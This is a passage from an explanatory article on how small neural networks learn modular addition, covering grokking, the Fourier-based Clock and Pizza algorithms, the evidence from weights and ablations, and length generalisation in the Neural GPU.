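# How neural networks learn arithmetic: Fourier solutions to modular addition and Neural GPUs that multiply

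## Background: memorising a table and learning a rule

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Arithmetic is convenient for testing these programs because every problem has one exact answer and researchers can generate as many problems as they need. Some networks trained only on problems and answers, without being shown how to calculate, learn a procedure that also works on problems they were not trained on. Two prominent examples are small networks that use waves to add numbers on a clock face, and the Neural GPU, a 2015 network that multiplies long binary numbers.

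Modular addition, or clock-face addition, means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, called the modulus. On an ordinary clock, p is 12, so 11 + 2 gives 1. When p is 113, the sum 100 + 50 gives 37.

### A table or a rule

If a network correctly answers 37 to that last problem, we still can't tell what method it used. The numbers run from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 problems, few enough for a program to keep the answers in a list. Even a small network could store much of that list. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on 30% of the table, about 3,830 pairs. The layer sizes they give imply roughly 226,000 weights, or about 59 for every training pair.

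There is direct evidence that networks store lists of answers, not just that they have room for them. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on a range of operations, including x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. On that operation, the networks got their training problems right but failed on the rest, even when training covered 95% of the table. In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the answers to as many as 3,000 of the training problems, and every network still reached 100% accuracy on its training set, including the scrambled answers. No rule of arithmetic produces the scrambled answers, so the networks must have stored at least those.

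*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a small example of addition modulo 5, with a training set of 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A stored list and the rule of addition fit these three facts equally well. They differ only on problems outside the training set, such as 2 + 4, where the rule gives 1 and the list has no entry.

### Two tests of a learned rule

So the test has to use problems outside the training set, and there are two ways to choose them. Held-out generalisation means correct answers on pairs from the same finite table that the researcher withheld, usually at random, while training on the rest. Length generalisation means correct answers on numbers longer than any in training.

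A network can pass the held-out test without being able to handle longer numbers. The length test does not make sense for the clock-face networks, because each number has its own input symbol and there is no symbol for 113 or above. A different modulus requires a different network.

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a very small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, written as digits. It answered 92% of them correctly. When Shintani added a leading zero to each number, writing 049+007 instead of 49+07, accuracy fell to 0.08%. On true three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, it was 0.02%. Training had already included all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, so missing digit facts cannot explain the failure. The network had a single narrow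 layer, so this is evidence that such a failure can happen, but not that it happens in transformers generally.

Shintani also shows how little a random hold-out may demand. Take a simple program that stores each digit-and-carry case it meets and assembles its answers from them. Given a random 80% of the two-digit sums, it scores 100% on the remaining 20%, because the 80% already contain every case. Withhold certain pairs of units digits altogether, and on the withheld sums its score is zero. A random hold-out therefore rules out storage of whole problems and leaves open storage of smaller pieces. (The complete set of 200 pieces, applied column by column, is of course just school addition, so the line between table and rule is less sharp than the two words suggest.)

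The opposite also occurs, where a model succeeds on longer problems but fails on ordinary unseen ones. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, define two kinds of length generalisation, probabilistic and robust. A model has the probabilistic kind at m digits if it solves five random problems of exactly m digits and five of at most m. For the robust kind, it must also solve every problem whose two numbers each consist of one digit repeated m times. They report that the Neural GPU, trained on binary numbers of up to 20 digits, passes the probabilistic test at 2,000 digits, but its robust score for multiplication is 8 digits or fewer. It therefore fails on some problems shorter than the longest it trained on. The probabilistic test can miss such failures because it uses only ten problems, and random long numbers rarely contain the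 patterns that cause trouble.

Papazov and colleagues built a network that does much better. They trained it on step-by-step records of a correct program adding numbers, with sums of at most three digits, and found no errors up to 3,850 binary or 2,450 decimal digits, where the computer's memory ran out. They don't call this proof. No general procedure can decide whether two programs of this kind agree on every input, so for numbers of unlimited length, tests can only add confidence. With a finite table, Nanda and colleagues could check every pair left out of training. But a perfect score on all 12,769 problems would still not show how the network obtains its answers, so one has to examine its internal workings to find out.

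### What is inside a small network

Nanda and colleagues' network is a one-layer transformer that takes the sequence "a b =" as input. It can serve as an example for the rest.

- Each number enters as a one-hot vector: a list of 113 entries, all 0 except for a single 1 at the position of that number. This code contains no hint that 5 lies next to 6.
- The embedding turns each one-hot vector into a list of 128 numbers by multiplying it with a matrix of weights. In effect every number from 0 to 112 gets its own adjustable list. The network adds a second list that marks the position in the sequence.
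- Attention brings the information together at the "=" sign. It scores how relevant each position is and turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. This last operation is the softmax. The shares then weight an average of the lists at the three positions, after a further multiplication by a matrix. Four such units, or heads, run side by side, and the network adds their results to the list already at "=". Call the sum x.
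- The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) computes 512 weighted sums of the entries of x, adds a constant to each, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. Each of the 512 results is the activation of one neuron. Without the ReLU this layer would be one more matrix multiplication.
- Further matrices turn the neuron activations, plus a copy of x that bypasses the MLP layer, into 113 logits, one score per possible answer. The highest logit is the prediction. A softmax over the logits gives probabilities.

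Training begins with random weights. The loss measures how bad the current answers are: for one problem it is −ln(probability of the correct answer), and the training loss is the average over the training set. Uniform guessing among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.73. The finished network had a loss of 0.00000024 on held-out pairs. Gradient descent lowers the training loss in small steps. It computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight w and moves each weight a little way downhill. Weight decay adds a pull towards zero:

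w ← w − η × (slope) − η × λ × w

Here η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. Nanda and colleagues used AdamW, a refinement of gradient descent that rescales the slope term, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. The decay therefore shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step, and a weight with no effect on the loss would halve in about 700 steps.

Reverse-engineering such a network means working out from its weights and activations which calculation it performs. Researchers usually check the resulting explanation by ablation, which means removing a part of the network and seeing whether the behaviour changes. They can set the part's output to zero or replace it with its average over all inputs. Nanda and colleagues did both to the copy of x that bypasses the MLP layer. The loss rose to three or four times its original, tiny value, but accuracy stayed the same, so they left that route out of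 their explanation. Zhao points out that an ablation can put the network into a state that no real input would produce, and that a part that is necessary on the tested inputs may have a substitute on others.

### Waves on a ring of numbers

The explanation of modular addition rests on one piece of mathematics: waves that fit a ring. Take p = 13, so that the numbers 0 to 12 lie in a circle and 0 follows 12. A wave of frequency k assigns to each number x the value cos(2πkx/13). For k = 2 it looks like this, with x running down the page:

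```
 x   value   -1         0         +1
 0    1.00              |         *
 1    0.57              |     *
 2   -0.35          *   |
 3   -0.97    *         |
 4   -0.75       *      |
 5    0.12              |*
 6    0.89              |        *
 7    0.89              |        *
 8    0.12              |*
 9   -0.75       *      |
10   -0.97    *         |
11   -0.35          *   |
12    0.57              |     *
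```

The wave completes two full swings in thirteen steps, so its value at x = 13 would be 1.00, the same as at x = 0. The wave joins up with itself around the ring only if k is a whole number. We write w_k for 2πk/p. The sine wave sin(w_k x) has the same shape as the cosine wave, shifted by a quarter of a swing. Together, the cosine and sine place x on a circle at the angle w_k x, and adding 1 to x turns the point by the fixed angle w_k. A Fourier feature is a quantity inside a network that varies with an input number in this way.

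Frequencies k and 13 − k give the same cosine, so only six different frequencies remain besides the constant (for p = 113 there are 56). These are enough to build anything. Any list of thirteen values g(0), …, g(12) is a sum of a constant and the six pairs of waves:

g(x) = a₀ + Σ (a_k cos(w_k x) + b_k sin(w_k x)), for k = 1 to 6

The constant a₀ is the average of the list. The coefficient a_k is 2/13 times the sum of g(x) cos(w_k x) over the thirteen values of x, and b_k is the same with sine in place of cosine. This calculation is called the discrete Fourier transform. It works because the product of any two different waves in the set sums to zero around the ring, so only the matching wave contributes to each coefficient.

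The transform is useful here because lists differ in how many coefficients they need. The list in the drawing needs only one, a₂ = 1. A one-hot list, with a 1 at x = 0 and zeros elsewhere, needs every cosine in equal strength (2/13 each). Thirteen arbitrary values generally need all thirteen coefficients, so if a trained network's weights need only a few, that is unlikely to be chance.

### The discovery of grokking

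Earlier studies of arithmetic in neural networks had mostly trained networks on unlimited examples and tested them on longer inputs. Power and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, instead used small finite tables and limited the training examples. They tested about a dozen operations, including addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, some polynomials, and the composition of permutations of five objects. They represented each element as an abstract symbol, trained a two-layer transformer on a random fraction of each table, and used the rest for validation.

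A network groks when it fits its training examples early and becomes accurate on held-out ones only much later. This effect seems to have been discovered by accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?*, a network had memorised its training examples but was failing on the others when the team member in charge went on vacation and forgot to stop the run. The network later became accurate on the unseen problems. The team, led by Alethea Power, named the effect grokking, after Robert Heinlein's science-fiction word for thorough understanding.

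The best-known example is division modulo 97, with half of the table used for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy barely moved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, which would normally be a reason to stop training, before falling again. The example is deliberately extreme, as the team switched off weight decay to show how late the improvement can start. In the one-layer network of Nanda and colleagues, trained with weight decay, held-out accuracy on addition modulo 113 rose after around 10,000 steps.

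The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of data. For the composition of permutations, with 25 to 30% of the table in training, removing 1% of the data increased the median time to reach 99% validation accuracy by 40 to 50%. The time to fit the training set hardly changed, and within a range of training-set sizes, final accuracy did not fall. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy rose more or less together, and Nanda and colleagues also found that the gap disappears. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most of the other adjustments that Power and colleagues tried. The later section on how a network moves from memorised answers to the rule covers why the delay exists.

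The choice of training pairs may matter as much as their number. A random split often puts (a, b) in training and its mirror image (b, a), which has the same answer, in validation. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, repeated the experiment on addition modulo 97, training on half the table but keeping mirror images on the same side of the split. Validation accuracy stayed low in all ten runs. They propose that the relevant quantity is coverage, the share of unordered pairs that appear in training in at least one order. In their random splits, grokking was incomplete at a coverage of 0.64 and clear at 0.70.

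The networks probably rely on more than swapping the two numbers round. Tian and colleagues trained without weight decay, and their threshold does not carry over to other training setups. Nanda and colleagues trained on a random 30% of the pairs, a coverage of only about 0.51 by the same formula, and their network reached nearly 100% accuracy on the held-out pairs. About seven in ten of those pairs had no mirror image in training, so the network must have had some other way to get them right.

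Power and colleagues found a clue to the rule a network learns for modular addition. They projected the trained network's output weights into two dimensions, with one point per number, and drew a line from each number to the one 8 places further on. The lines followed the circular order of the numbers, which the input had not supplied. The picture didn't show how the network calculated its answers, which Nanda and colleagues worked out a year later with the discrete Fourier transform.

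## The Fourier algorithm for modular addition

Each wave places the numbers on a circle, so adding b to a number rotates its point by an angle w_k b. A sum that goes past p wraps around automatically, so taking the remainder needs no separate step. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a straight line.

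Nanda and colleagues found that their trained network adds numbers by representing them as rotations and combining those rotations. They called this procedure Fourier multiplication because combining two rotations involves multiplying sines and cosines. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) credits Zhong and colleagues (2023) with the shorter name, the Clock algorithm.

### Adding angles step by step

The algorithm carries out steps 1 to 3 separately for each of a few frequencies k, and step 4 combines the results.

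1. Place both inputs on the circle. The number a becomes the pair cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a), and b becomes cos(w_k b), sin(w_k b). The embedding can do this, because it holds a separate adjustable list for every number.

2. Add the two angles. Write A for w_k a and B for w_k b. The angle-sum identities of school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of w_k(a+b):

   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

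   sin(A + B) = cos A sin B + sin A cos B

3. Score every candidate answer c by how closely its angle matches that of the sum:

   cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = cos(w_k(a+b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b)) sin(w_k c)

4. Add up the scores over the frequencies, each with its own strength α_k. The total is the logit of c:

   logit(c) = Σ α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c))

Step 2 is the hard step for a neural network because it multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, and a matrix multiplication can only form weighted sums. The products have to come from the attention heads or the ReLU. Step 3 needs only weighted sums, because cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are fixed for each candidate c and can serve as weights in the output matrix.

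The score in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because a+b−c is then a multiple of p. For a prime p, no other candidate reaches 1 at any frequency from 1 to p−1. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) accordingly describe the remainder as the c that maximises cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p). If p is not prime, some frequencies produce ties. For example, with p = 12 and k = 3, candidates four apart get the same score.

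If p = 13, a = 9 and b = 7, the sum is 16, so the answer should be 3. At frequency 1, each step around the ring is 27.7°, which puts 9 at 249° and 7 at 194°.

- For 9, the cosine is −0.355 and the sine −0.935.
- For 7, the cosine is −0.971 and the sine −0.239.
- The cosine of the sum is (−0.355)(−0.971) − (−0.935)(−0.239), about 0.12.
- The sine of the sum is (−0.935)(−0.971) + (−0.355)(−0.239), about 0.99.

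These are the cosine and sine of 83°, the position of the number 3. The two angles add up to 443°, which is 83° more than a full turn. Cosine and sine repeat every full turn, so the calculation needs no separate step to subtract 13.

### Why one frequency is not enough

The scores of all thirteen candidates show how narrow the win is. Candidates at equal distances on either side of 3 share a row.

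| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.89 | −0.75 | 0.14 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 0 and 6 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 7 and 12 | −0.35 | −0.97 | −1.33 |
| 8 and 11 | −0.75 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| 9 and 10 | −0.97 | −0.35 | −1.33 |

The margin is the gap between the logit of the correct answer and the highest logit of any wrong answer. With frequency 1 alone, the margin is about 0.11, because 2 and 4 are next to 3 on the circle. Frequency 5 alone has the same margin, because it gives the same thirteen values in a different order, with 8 and 11 now about 0.11 below the correct answer. The sum of the two frequencies has a margin of about 1.31, because the wrong answers that score almost as high as the correct one at one frequency score low at the other, so no wrong answer scores well on both.

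A small margin still gives the right answer, but it leaves much of the probability on neighbouring answers, which raises the loss. A network can widen the margin by multiplying all its logits by the same factor. To reduce the combined probability of the wrong answers to one in a million, it would have to multiply the frequency-1 logits by about 127, but the two-frequency logits by only about 12. Larger factors require larger weights, which weight decay shrinks.

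For p = 113 a single frequency is far worse, with a margin of only 0.0015. Nanda and colleagues show how their network's frequencies make up for one another. At frequency 14, numbers 8 apart are almost indistinguishable, since 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full round, and a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35 the same candidate scores −0.990. A candidate wrong by 16 does well at both (0.994 and 0.961), but its score at frequency 52 is negative. If all five of the network's frequencies had equal strength, the margin would be about 2.41, and the closest rivals would be the candidates wrong by 16. (The same arithmetic may explain the picture that Power and colleagues drew, in which steps of 8 traced a circle. If their modulus was 97, numbers 8 apart are neighbours at frequency 12, because 8 × 12 = 96.)

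In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their theorem assumes that the frequencies are drawn at random and added at equal strength. For p = 113, it guarantees that four such frequencies give a margin above 0.4 at least half the time. In the networks they trained, the number of frequencies also followed a logarithmic curve as the modulus grew. A few networks settled on one frequency, but only at the edge of the range of training settings that the team searched.

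### Finding the waves in a trained network

Nanda and colleagues traced the calculation through the weights of their p = 113 network, from input to output, to show that it uses this algorithm.

They began with the embedding, which represents each number from 0 to 112 as a list of 128 entries. For each entry, they took its values across all 113 numbers and applied the discrete Fourier transform. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had more than negligible strength. Later parts of the network use five of these, called the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. So few strong frequencies would be unlikely by chance. But periodic embeddings are only the first step of the Clock algorithm, and a different algorithm could also start from them.

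Attention is where the inputs first meet. The "=" position gives itself at most 0.4% of the attention, so each head in effect divides its attention between a and b. The share that goes to a follows this formula closely:

share of a ≈ 0.5 + α(cos(w_k a) − cos(w_k b)) + β(sin(w_k a) − sin(w_k b))

Each of the four heads has a single frequency k (35, 42, 52 and 42) and its own constants α and β. The formula reproduces between 97.9% and 99.1% of the variance. Each head multiplies its attention shares by the lists it moves to "=", and in the heads of frequency 35 and 52, those lists consist almost entirely of waves of that head's frequency. Multiplying a wave in b by a wave in a gives the kind of product that step 2 requires.

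The shares of the two heads of frequency 42, by contrast, add up to almost exactly 1 on every input. Both heads also move nearly the same mixture of all five key frequencies, so the shares' dependence on a and b cancels, leaving a plain sum of the two inputs. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these heads only amplify the embeddings, which weight decay keeps small.

They fitted each MLP neuron's activation with a degree-2 polynomial at a single frequency, using sines and cosines of w_k a and w_k b and products of two of these. For 433 of the 512 neurons, one key frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. This is evidence against a stored table, because a neuron that responded to one memorised pair would need every frequency in equal strength, like the one-hot list described earlier.

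The most specific evidence comes from the output map, the matrix that turns 512 neuron activations into 113 logits. It has a rank of approximately 10, which means that ten weighted sums of the activations determine almost everything about the logits. The ten belong to the cosine and sine of the five key frequencies. A matrix built from those ten alone differs from the real one by less than 0.55% of its overall size. The Clock algorithm predicts what the ten sums should be, namely cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)). For the cosine at k = 14, Nanda and colleagues measured:

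44.6 cos(w₁₄a) cos(w₁₄b) − 43.6 sin(w₁₄a) sin(w₁₄b)

The two coefficients have to match because any difference between them adds a wave in a − b, which doesn't help find a + b. Here the expression equals 44.1 cos(w₁₄(a+b)) plus 0.5 cos(w₁₄(a−b)), so the unwanted wave is about 1% as strong as the wanted one. In each of the ten sums, a single wave in a + b explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. A network that merely contained waves and found its answers in some other way would be unlikely to have such closely matched coefficients.

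Finally, they fitted the formula from step 4 to all 113 × 113 × 113 logits, about 1.4 million. The formula has five adjustable numbers, the strengths α_k, and it explained 95% of the variance. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid, 2026) reports a similar figure from the published weights. Once each problem's average logit is subtracted, the five frequencies explain 96.9% of the remaining variance. The paper also confirms that the network solves all 12,769 problems.

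### Cutting and replacing parts

Even though the formulas fit closely, the waves might be a by-product, and the answers might come from the few per cent that the formulas miss. Nanda and colleagues tested this by changing the trained network and measuring the loss again.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the activations of the 433 neurons with their fitted polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
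| Replace the softmax in attention with a straight-line approximation | 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten sums at the output of the MLP layer | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b in the neuron activations | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the five-term formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten sums and keep everything else | 5.27 |
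| Set the path that bypasses attention to zero | 19.1 |
| Set the attention heads to zero | 24.3 |

Without the ten sums, the loss is 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of uniform guessing. The rest of what the neurons pass to the output isn't enough to answer the problems, which rules out a stored table that could work in place of the waves. The team also removed frequencies from the logits one at a time. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, but removing any other frequency did not raise it.

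Five of the replacements lower the loss, the last of them to about a fifth of its original value. So a simplified copy of the network, containing only what the Clock algorithm calls for, performs better than the original. This suggests that the discarded remainder is noise that slightly disturbs the calculation. The size of the improvement is easy to overstate, though. A single wrong answer among the 12,769 would push the average loss above 0.00005, so the original and all the networks with losses near 10⁻⁷ answer every tested problem correctly. They differ only in how much probability they give the correct answers.

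Replacing the 433 neurons is a limited test because it left the other 79 unchanged and doesn't show what they do. The tests that keep only the ten sums, or only the key frequencies in the logits, cover the output of the whole layer.

### Other seeds, depths and moduli

All of this describes one network. Nanda and colleagues trained four more of the same design from different random starting weights, and each ended up with a different set of three or four key frequencies. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11, while removing everything else lowered it to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The networks thus use their key frequencies in the same way, though chance determines which ones they use.

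The team then varied the setup and refitted the formula from step 4. Some runs used dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, instead of weight decay.

| Setup | Runs | Key frequencies | Logit variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 113, 40% to 90% of pairs in training | 6 | 2 to 5 | 63.9% to 99.0% |
| p = 109 | 5 | 4 or 5 | 95.2% to 98.5% |
| p = 53 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 88.5% to 98.2% |
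| Two layers | 5 | 3 to 5 | 84.0% to 91.8% |
| Dropout of 50% | 3 | 5 to 7 | 86.1% to 89.4% |
| Dropout of 20% | 3 | 8 or 9 | 71.3% to 74.2% |

Nanda and colleagues conclude that every network that generalised under weight decay uses some variation of the algorithm. The table supports this for one-layer networks with moduli near 113, but the evidence is less clear for the other networks. In the two-layer networks, the formula leaves between 8% and 16% of the variance unexplained, and the embeddings of the dropout networks are not concentrated on a few frequencies. The networks with 20% dropout were also less accurate, at about 99.6%. For p = 53, the networks generalised only after the team raised the weight decay from 1 to 5. The team also trained networks for p = 401, but their summary of the fits does not include any.

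The 63.9% figure comes from a single run, trained on 80% of the pairs, with two key frequencies, 38 and 41. This network was more than 99.95% accurate on the held-out pairs, yet the formula misses over a third of the variation in its logits, so "some variation of the algorithm" can include networks that the formula fits only loosely. The MLP layer does compute waves in a + b at those two frequencies, with 94.1% of the variance explained on average. Most of the missing variation therefore probably lies at frequencies that the analysis did not count as key.

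Similar waves appear in different kinds of networks. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) reports them in a transformer trained on addition modulo 23. For three inputs x, y and z, the transformer's layers compute terms of the form cos(2πk(x+y+z)/23 + φ), where φ is a fixed shift. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds that the angle-sum identities account well for signals inside a diffusion model, a type of network that produces its answer as an image.

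Networks don't always use a small number of frequencies. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a simpler network with 512 neurons learned addition modulo 23. Each neuron again used a single frequency, but together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer learn all the frequencies when they take one-hot inputs directly, and that adding either a trainable embedding or more layers sharply reduces the number.

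### Where the multiplication happens

The Clock formula leaves only 5% of the logit variance in the original network unexplained, but it can fit fairly well even when the logits depend on a − b. The Pizza algorithm, which averages points on the circle instead of adding angles, produces logits of the Clock form multiplied by |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|. The Clock formula omits this factor but would still explain about 81% of the variance in those logits. The 95% explained in the original network is too high for pure Pizza logits, but it doesn't rule out some dependence on a − b.

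In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined networks for p = 59, including one with trainable attention that an earlier study had published as an example of the Clock algorithm. For each frequency, they collected the weighted sums that enter the neurons before the ReLU and looked at the shape these form over all pairs of inputs. The points filled a disc, as they would if the network simply added the point for a to the point for b. They would have lain on a circle if attention had already added the angles. The neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close together.

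That conclusion depends on a narrower definition of the Clock algorithm, in which attention alone adds the angles. Nanda and colleagues attributed step 2 to attention and the MLP layer together. They made their strongest measurements, the ten sums and the ablations of the output, after the ReLU, so a disc before the ReLU does not contradict those results. The disc does raise doubts about how much of the multiplication attention performs.

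In the p = 113 network, attention seems to do little of the multiplication. Only the heads of frequency 35 and 52 form products, since the two heads of frequency 42 cancel each other out. The products for the other three key frequencies, 14, 41 and 42, must then arise mainly in the MLP layer.

The network also does not multiply exactly. Fuentes and colleagues isolated the calculation at each key frequency and moved one input slightly away from its place on the circle. If the network added angles perfectly, a tiny circle of such displacements would produce another circle. In the trained network, the result was typically an ellipse about 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as it was wide. It was also mirror-reversed at some inputs, from about 1% of the sampled points at frequency 14 to 21% at frequency 42. The network was trained only on whole numbers, with all five frequencies acting together, so training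 did not require the product at each frequency to be correct everywhere.

A ReLU only replaces negative values with zero, so it isn't obvious how it can produce products. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that Nanda and colleagues described the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the layer computes the outputs from the inputs. Yip and colleagues worked out this step for networks with fixed attention, where the MLP layer has to do all the multiplying.

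## Addition without attention: averaging points and pooling neurons

A network with fixed attention gives a and b the same weight on every problem, so before the MLP layer it can only add the list of numbers for a to the list for b. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that these networks still learn modular addition and, like other networks, place the inputs on circles. They named the method the Pizza algorithm because it works with points inside the circle and divides the disc into slices.

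### The midpoint of two numbers

The numbers of a 12-hour clock lie on a circle, 30° apart, starting with 0 at 0°. The numbers 1 and 3 are at 30° and 90°, and the point halfway between them lies in the direction of 60°. Doubling that angle gives 120°, which is the position of 4, the sum of 1 and 3. This works because the direction of the midpoint is the average of the two angles, or half their sum.

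The numbers 7 and 9 also add up to 4 on this clock. Their midpoint lies at 240°, opposite the midpoint of 1 and 3, and doubling 240° gives 480°, which is 120° again. All pairs that add up to 4 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, and each of the other sums has its own line. To find the answer, the network has to work out which line the midpoint is on, regardless of which side of the centre it falls.

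With A for w_k a and B for w_k b, the midpoint is

cos((A − B)/2) × (cos((A + B)/2), sin((A + B)/2))

The pair in brackets gives the line. The factor in front gives the distance from the centre, with a minus sign if the midpoint is on the far side. The network still has to double the angle and drop the sign, and absolute values can do both. Zhong and colleagues use the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

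which is never wrong by more than 0.17. Two ReLU neurons make an absolute value, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Applied to the two coordinates of the midpoint, the approximation gives roughly |cos((A − B)/2)| cos(A + B). The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives the matching sine. The network then compares the result with each candidate c, as in the last steps of the Clock algorithm:

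logit(c) = |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| × cos(w_k(a + b − c))

This is the Clock logit multiplied by a factor that depends only on how far apart a and b are. The factor is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't change which one scores highest at that frequency, but it shrinks the margin.

Trained networks use more neurons for this than the approximation needs. In a network with two hidden layers and no attention, 44 neurons contributed to one circle. Their weighted sum closely followed 8 cos(2t + 2), a cosine of the doubled angle with a constant shift.

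### Opposite points

The midpoint moves towards the centre as the two numbers move apart:

| Hours apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of midpoint from centre | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0 |

The numbers 5 and 11 add up to 4 as well, but they lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock. The centre is also the midpoint of 0 and 6, which add up to 6, and of 1 and 7, which add up to 8. All six pairs of opposite numbers have different sums but the same midpoint, so the network cannot use this circle to tell the sums apart.

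Adding more circles of the same kind doesn't fully solve the problem on a 12-hour clock. At frequency 2, neighbouring numbers are 60° apart, so 5 and 11 both lie at 300° and their midpoint is at full distance from the centre. But 4 and 10 also share a position, so they get the same score. Every frequency has one of these two defects, because numbers six apart are opposite at odd frequencies, which puts their midpoint at the centre, and coincide at even ones, which gives them the same score.

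Zhong and colleagues found that networks can use the second circle differently, in what they call an accompanying pizza. The network takes the midpoint at frequency 2k but compares it with the candidates at frequency k, with a minus sign:

score(c) = −cos(w_k(a − b)) × cos(w_k(a + b − c))

For 5 and 11 the first factor is 1, so the score equals the full Clock score and is highest at 4. For two equal numbers the first factor is −1, so the score is lowest at the right answer. The accompanying circle therefore needs less weight than the main one.

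If the modulus is odd, no two points are exactly opposite, and ordinary circles of different frequencies can compensate for one another. The p = 59 network that the team studied had main circles with frequencies 3, 17 and 44. Numbers 10 apart are almost opposite at frequency 3, where the factor |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| is 0.027, but at frequency 17 the factor is 0.93.

### Tests on trained networks

The team compared two one-layer transformers for p = 59, both trained on 80% of the pairs. One had fixed attention and the other had ordinary, trainable attention, like the network of Nanda and colleagues.

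| Measurement | Fixed attention | Trainable attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetry compares how a logit responds to a small change in the embedding of a and to the same change in the embedding of b. The responses are identical if the network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, and they generally differ if it multiplies them. The 99.37% score with fixed attention is weak evidence for the Pizza algorithm, because the two embeddings reach the MLP layer almost entirely as a sum and nearly any algorithm would score close to 100%. The 33.36% score with trainable attention is more informative, because it means that the network does more than add the embeddings.

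Distance irrelevance measures how much the logit of the correct answer varies among pairs that are equally far apart, relative to its variation over all pairs. A low value means the distance largely determines the logit, as the Pizza formula predicts.

In the most direct test, the team kept one circle of the embedding at a time, removed everything else, and fitted both formulas to all 205,379 logits. For each of the three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%.

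With only one circle, the fixed-attention network was 32.8% accurate, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between a and b, as expected from the problem with opposite points. It was 91.4% accurate with the three main circles and 100% accurate when their accompanying circles were added. Zhong and colleagues also report 99.7% accuracy without the accompanying circles, but don't explain the difference from 91.4%. They suspect that the accompanying circles help early in training and that weight decay later prunes them.

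To see how attention affects the choice of algorithm, the researchers trained networks whose attention was part fixed and part trainable. The attention rate runs from 0 (fully fixed) to 1 (fully trainable). As the rate rose, the measurements switched fairly sharply from Pizza values to Clock values. In wider networks the switch came at a higher rate, perhaps because a wider MLP layer can do more of the computation. But trainable attention does not rule out the Pizza algorithm. After several tries with networks of width 1,024, the researchers obtained one with fully trainable attention, a gradient symmetry of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156.

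The analysis of the switch covers only networks whose embeddings form clean circles, about 34% of the one-layer transformers the team trained and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In the others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and the team left studying those networks' algorithms to future work.

### What neurons do together

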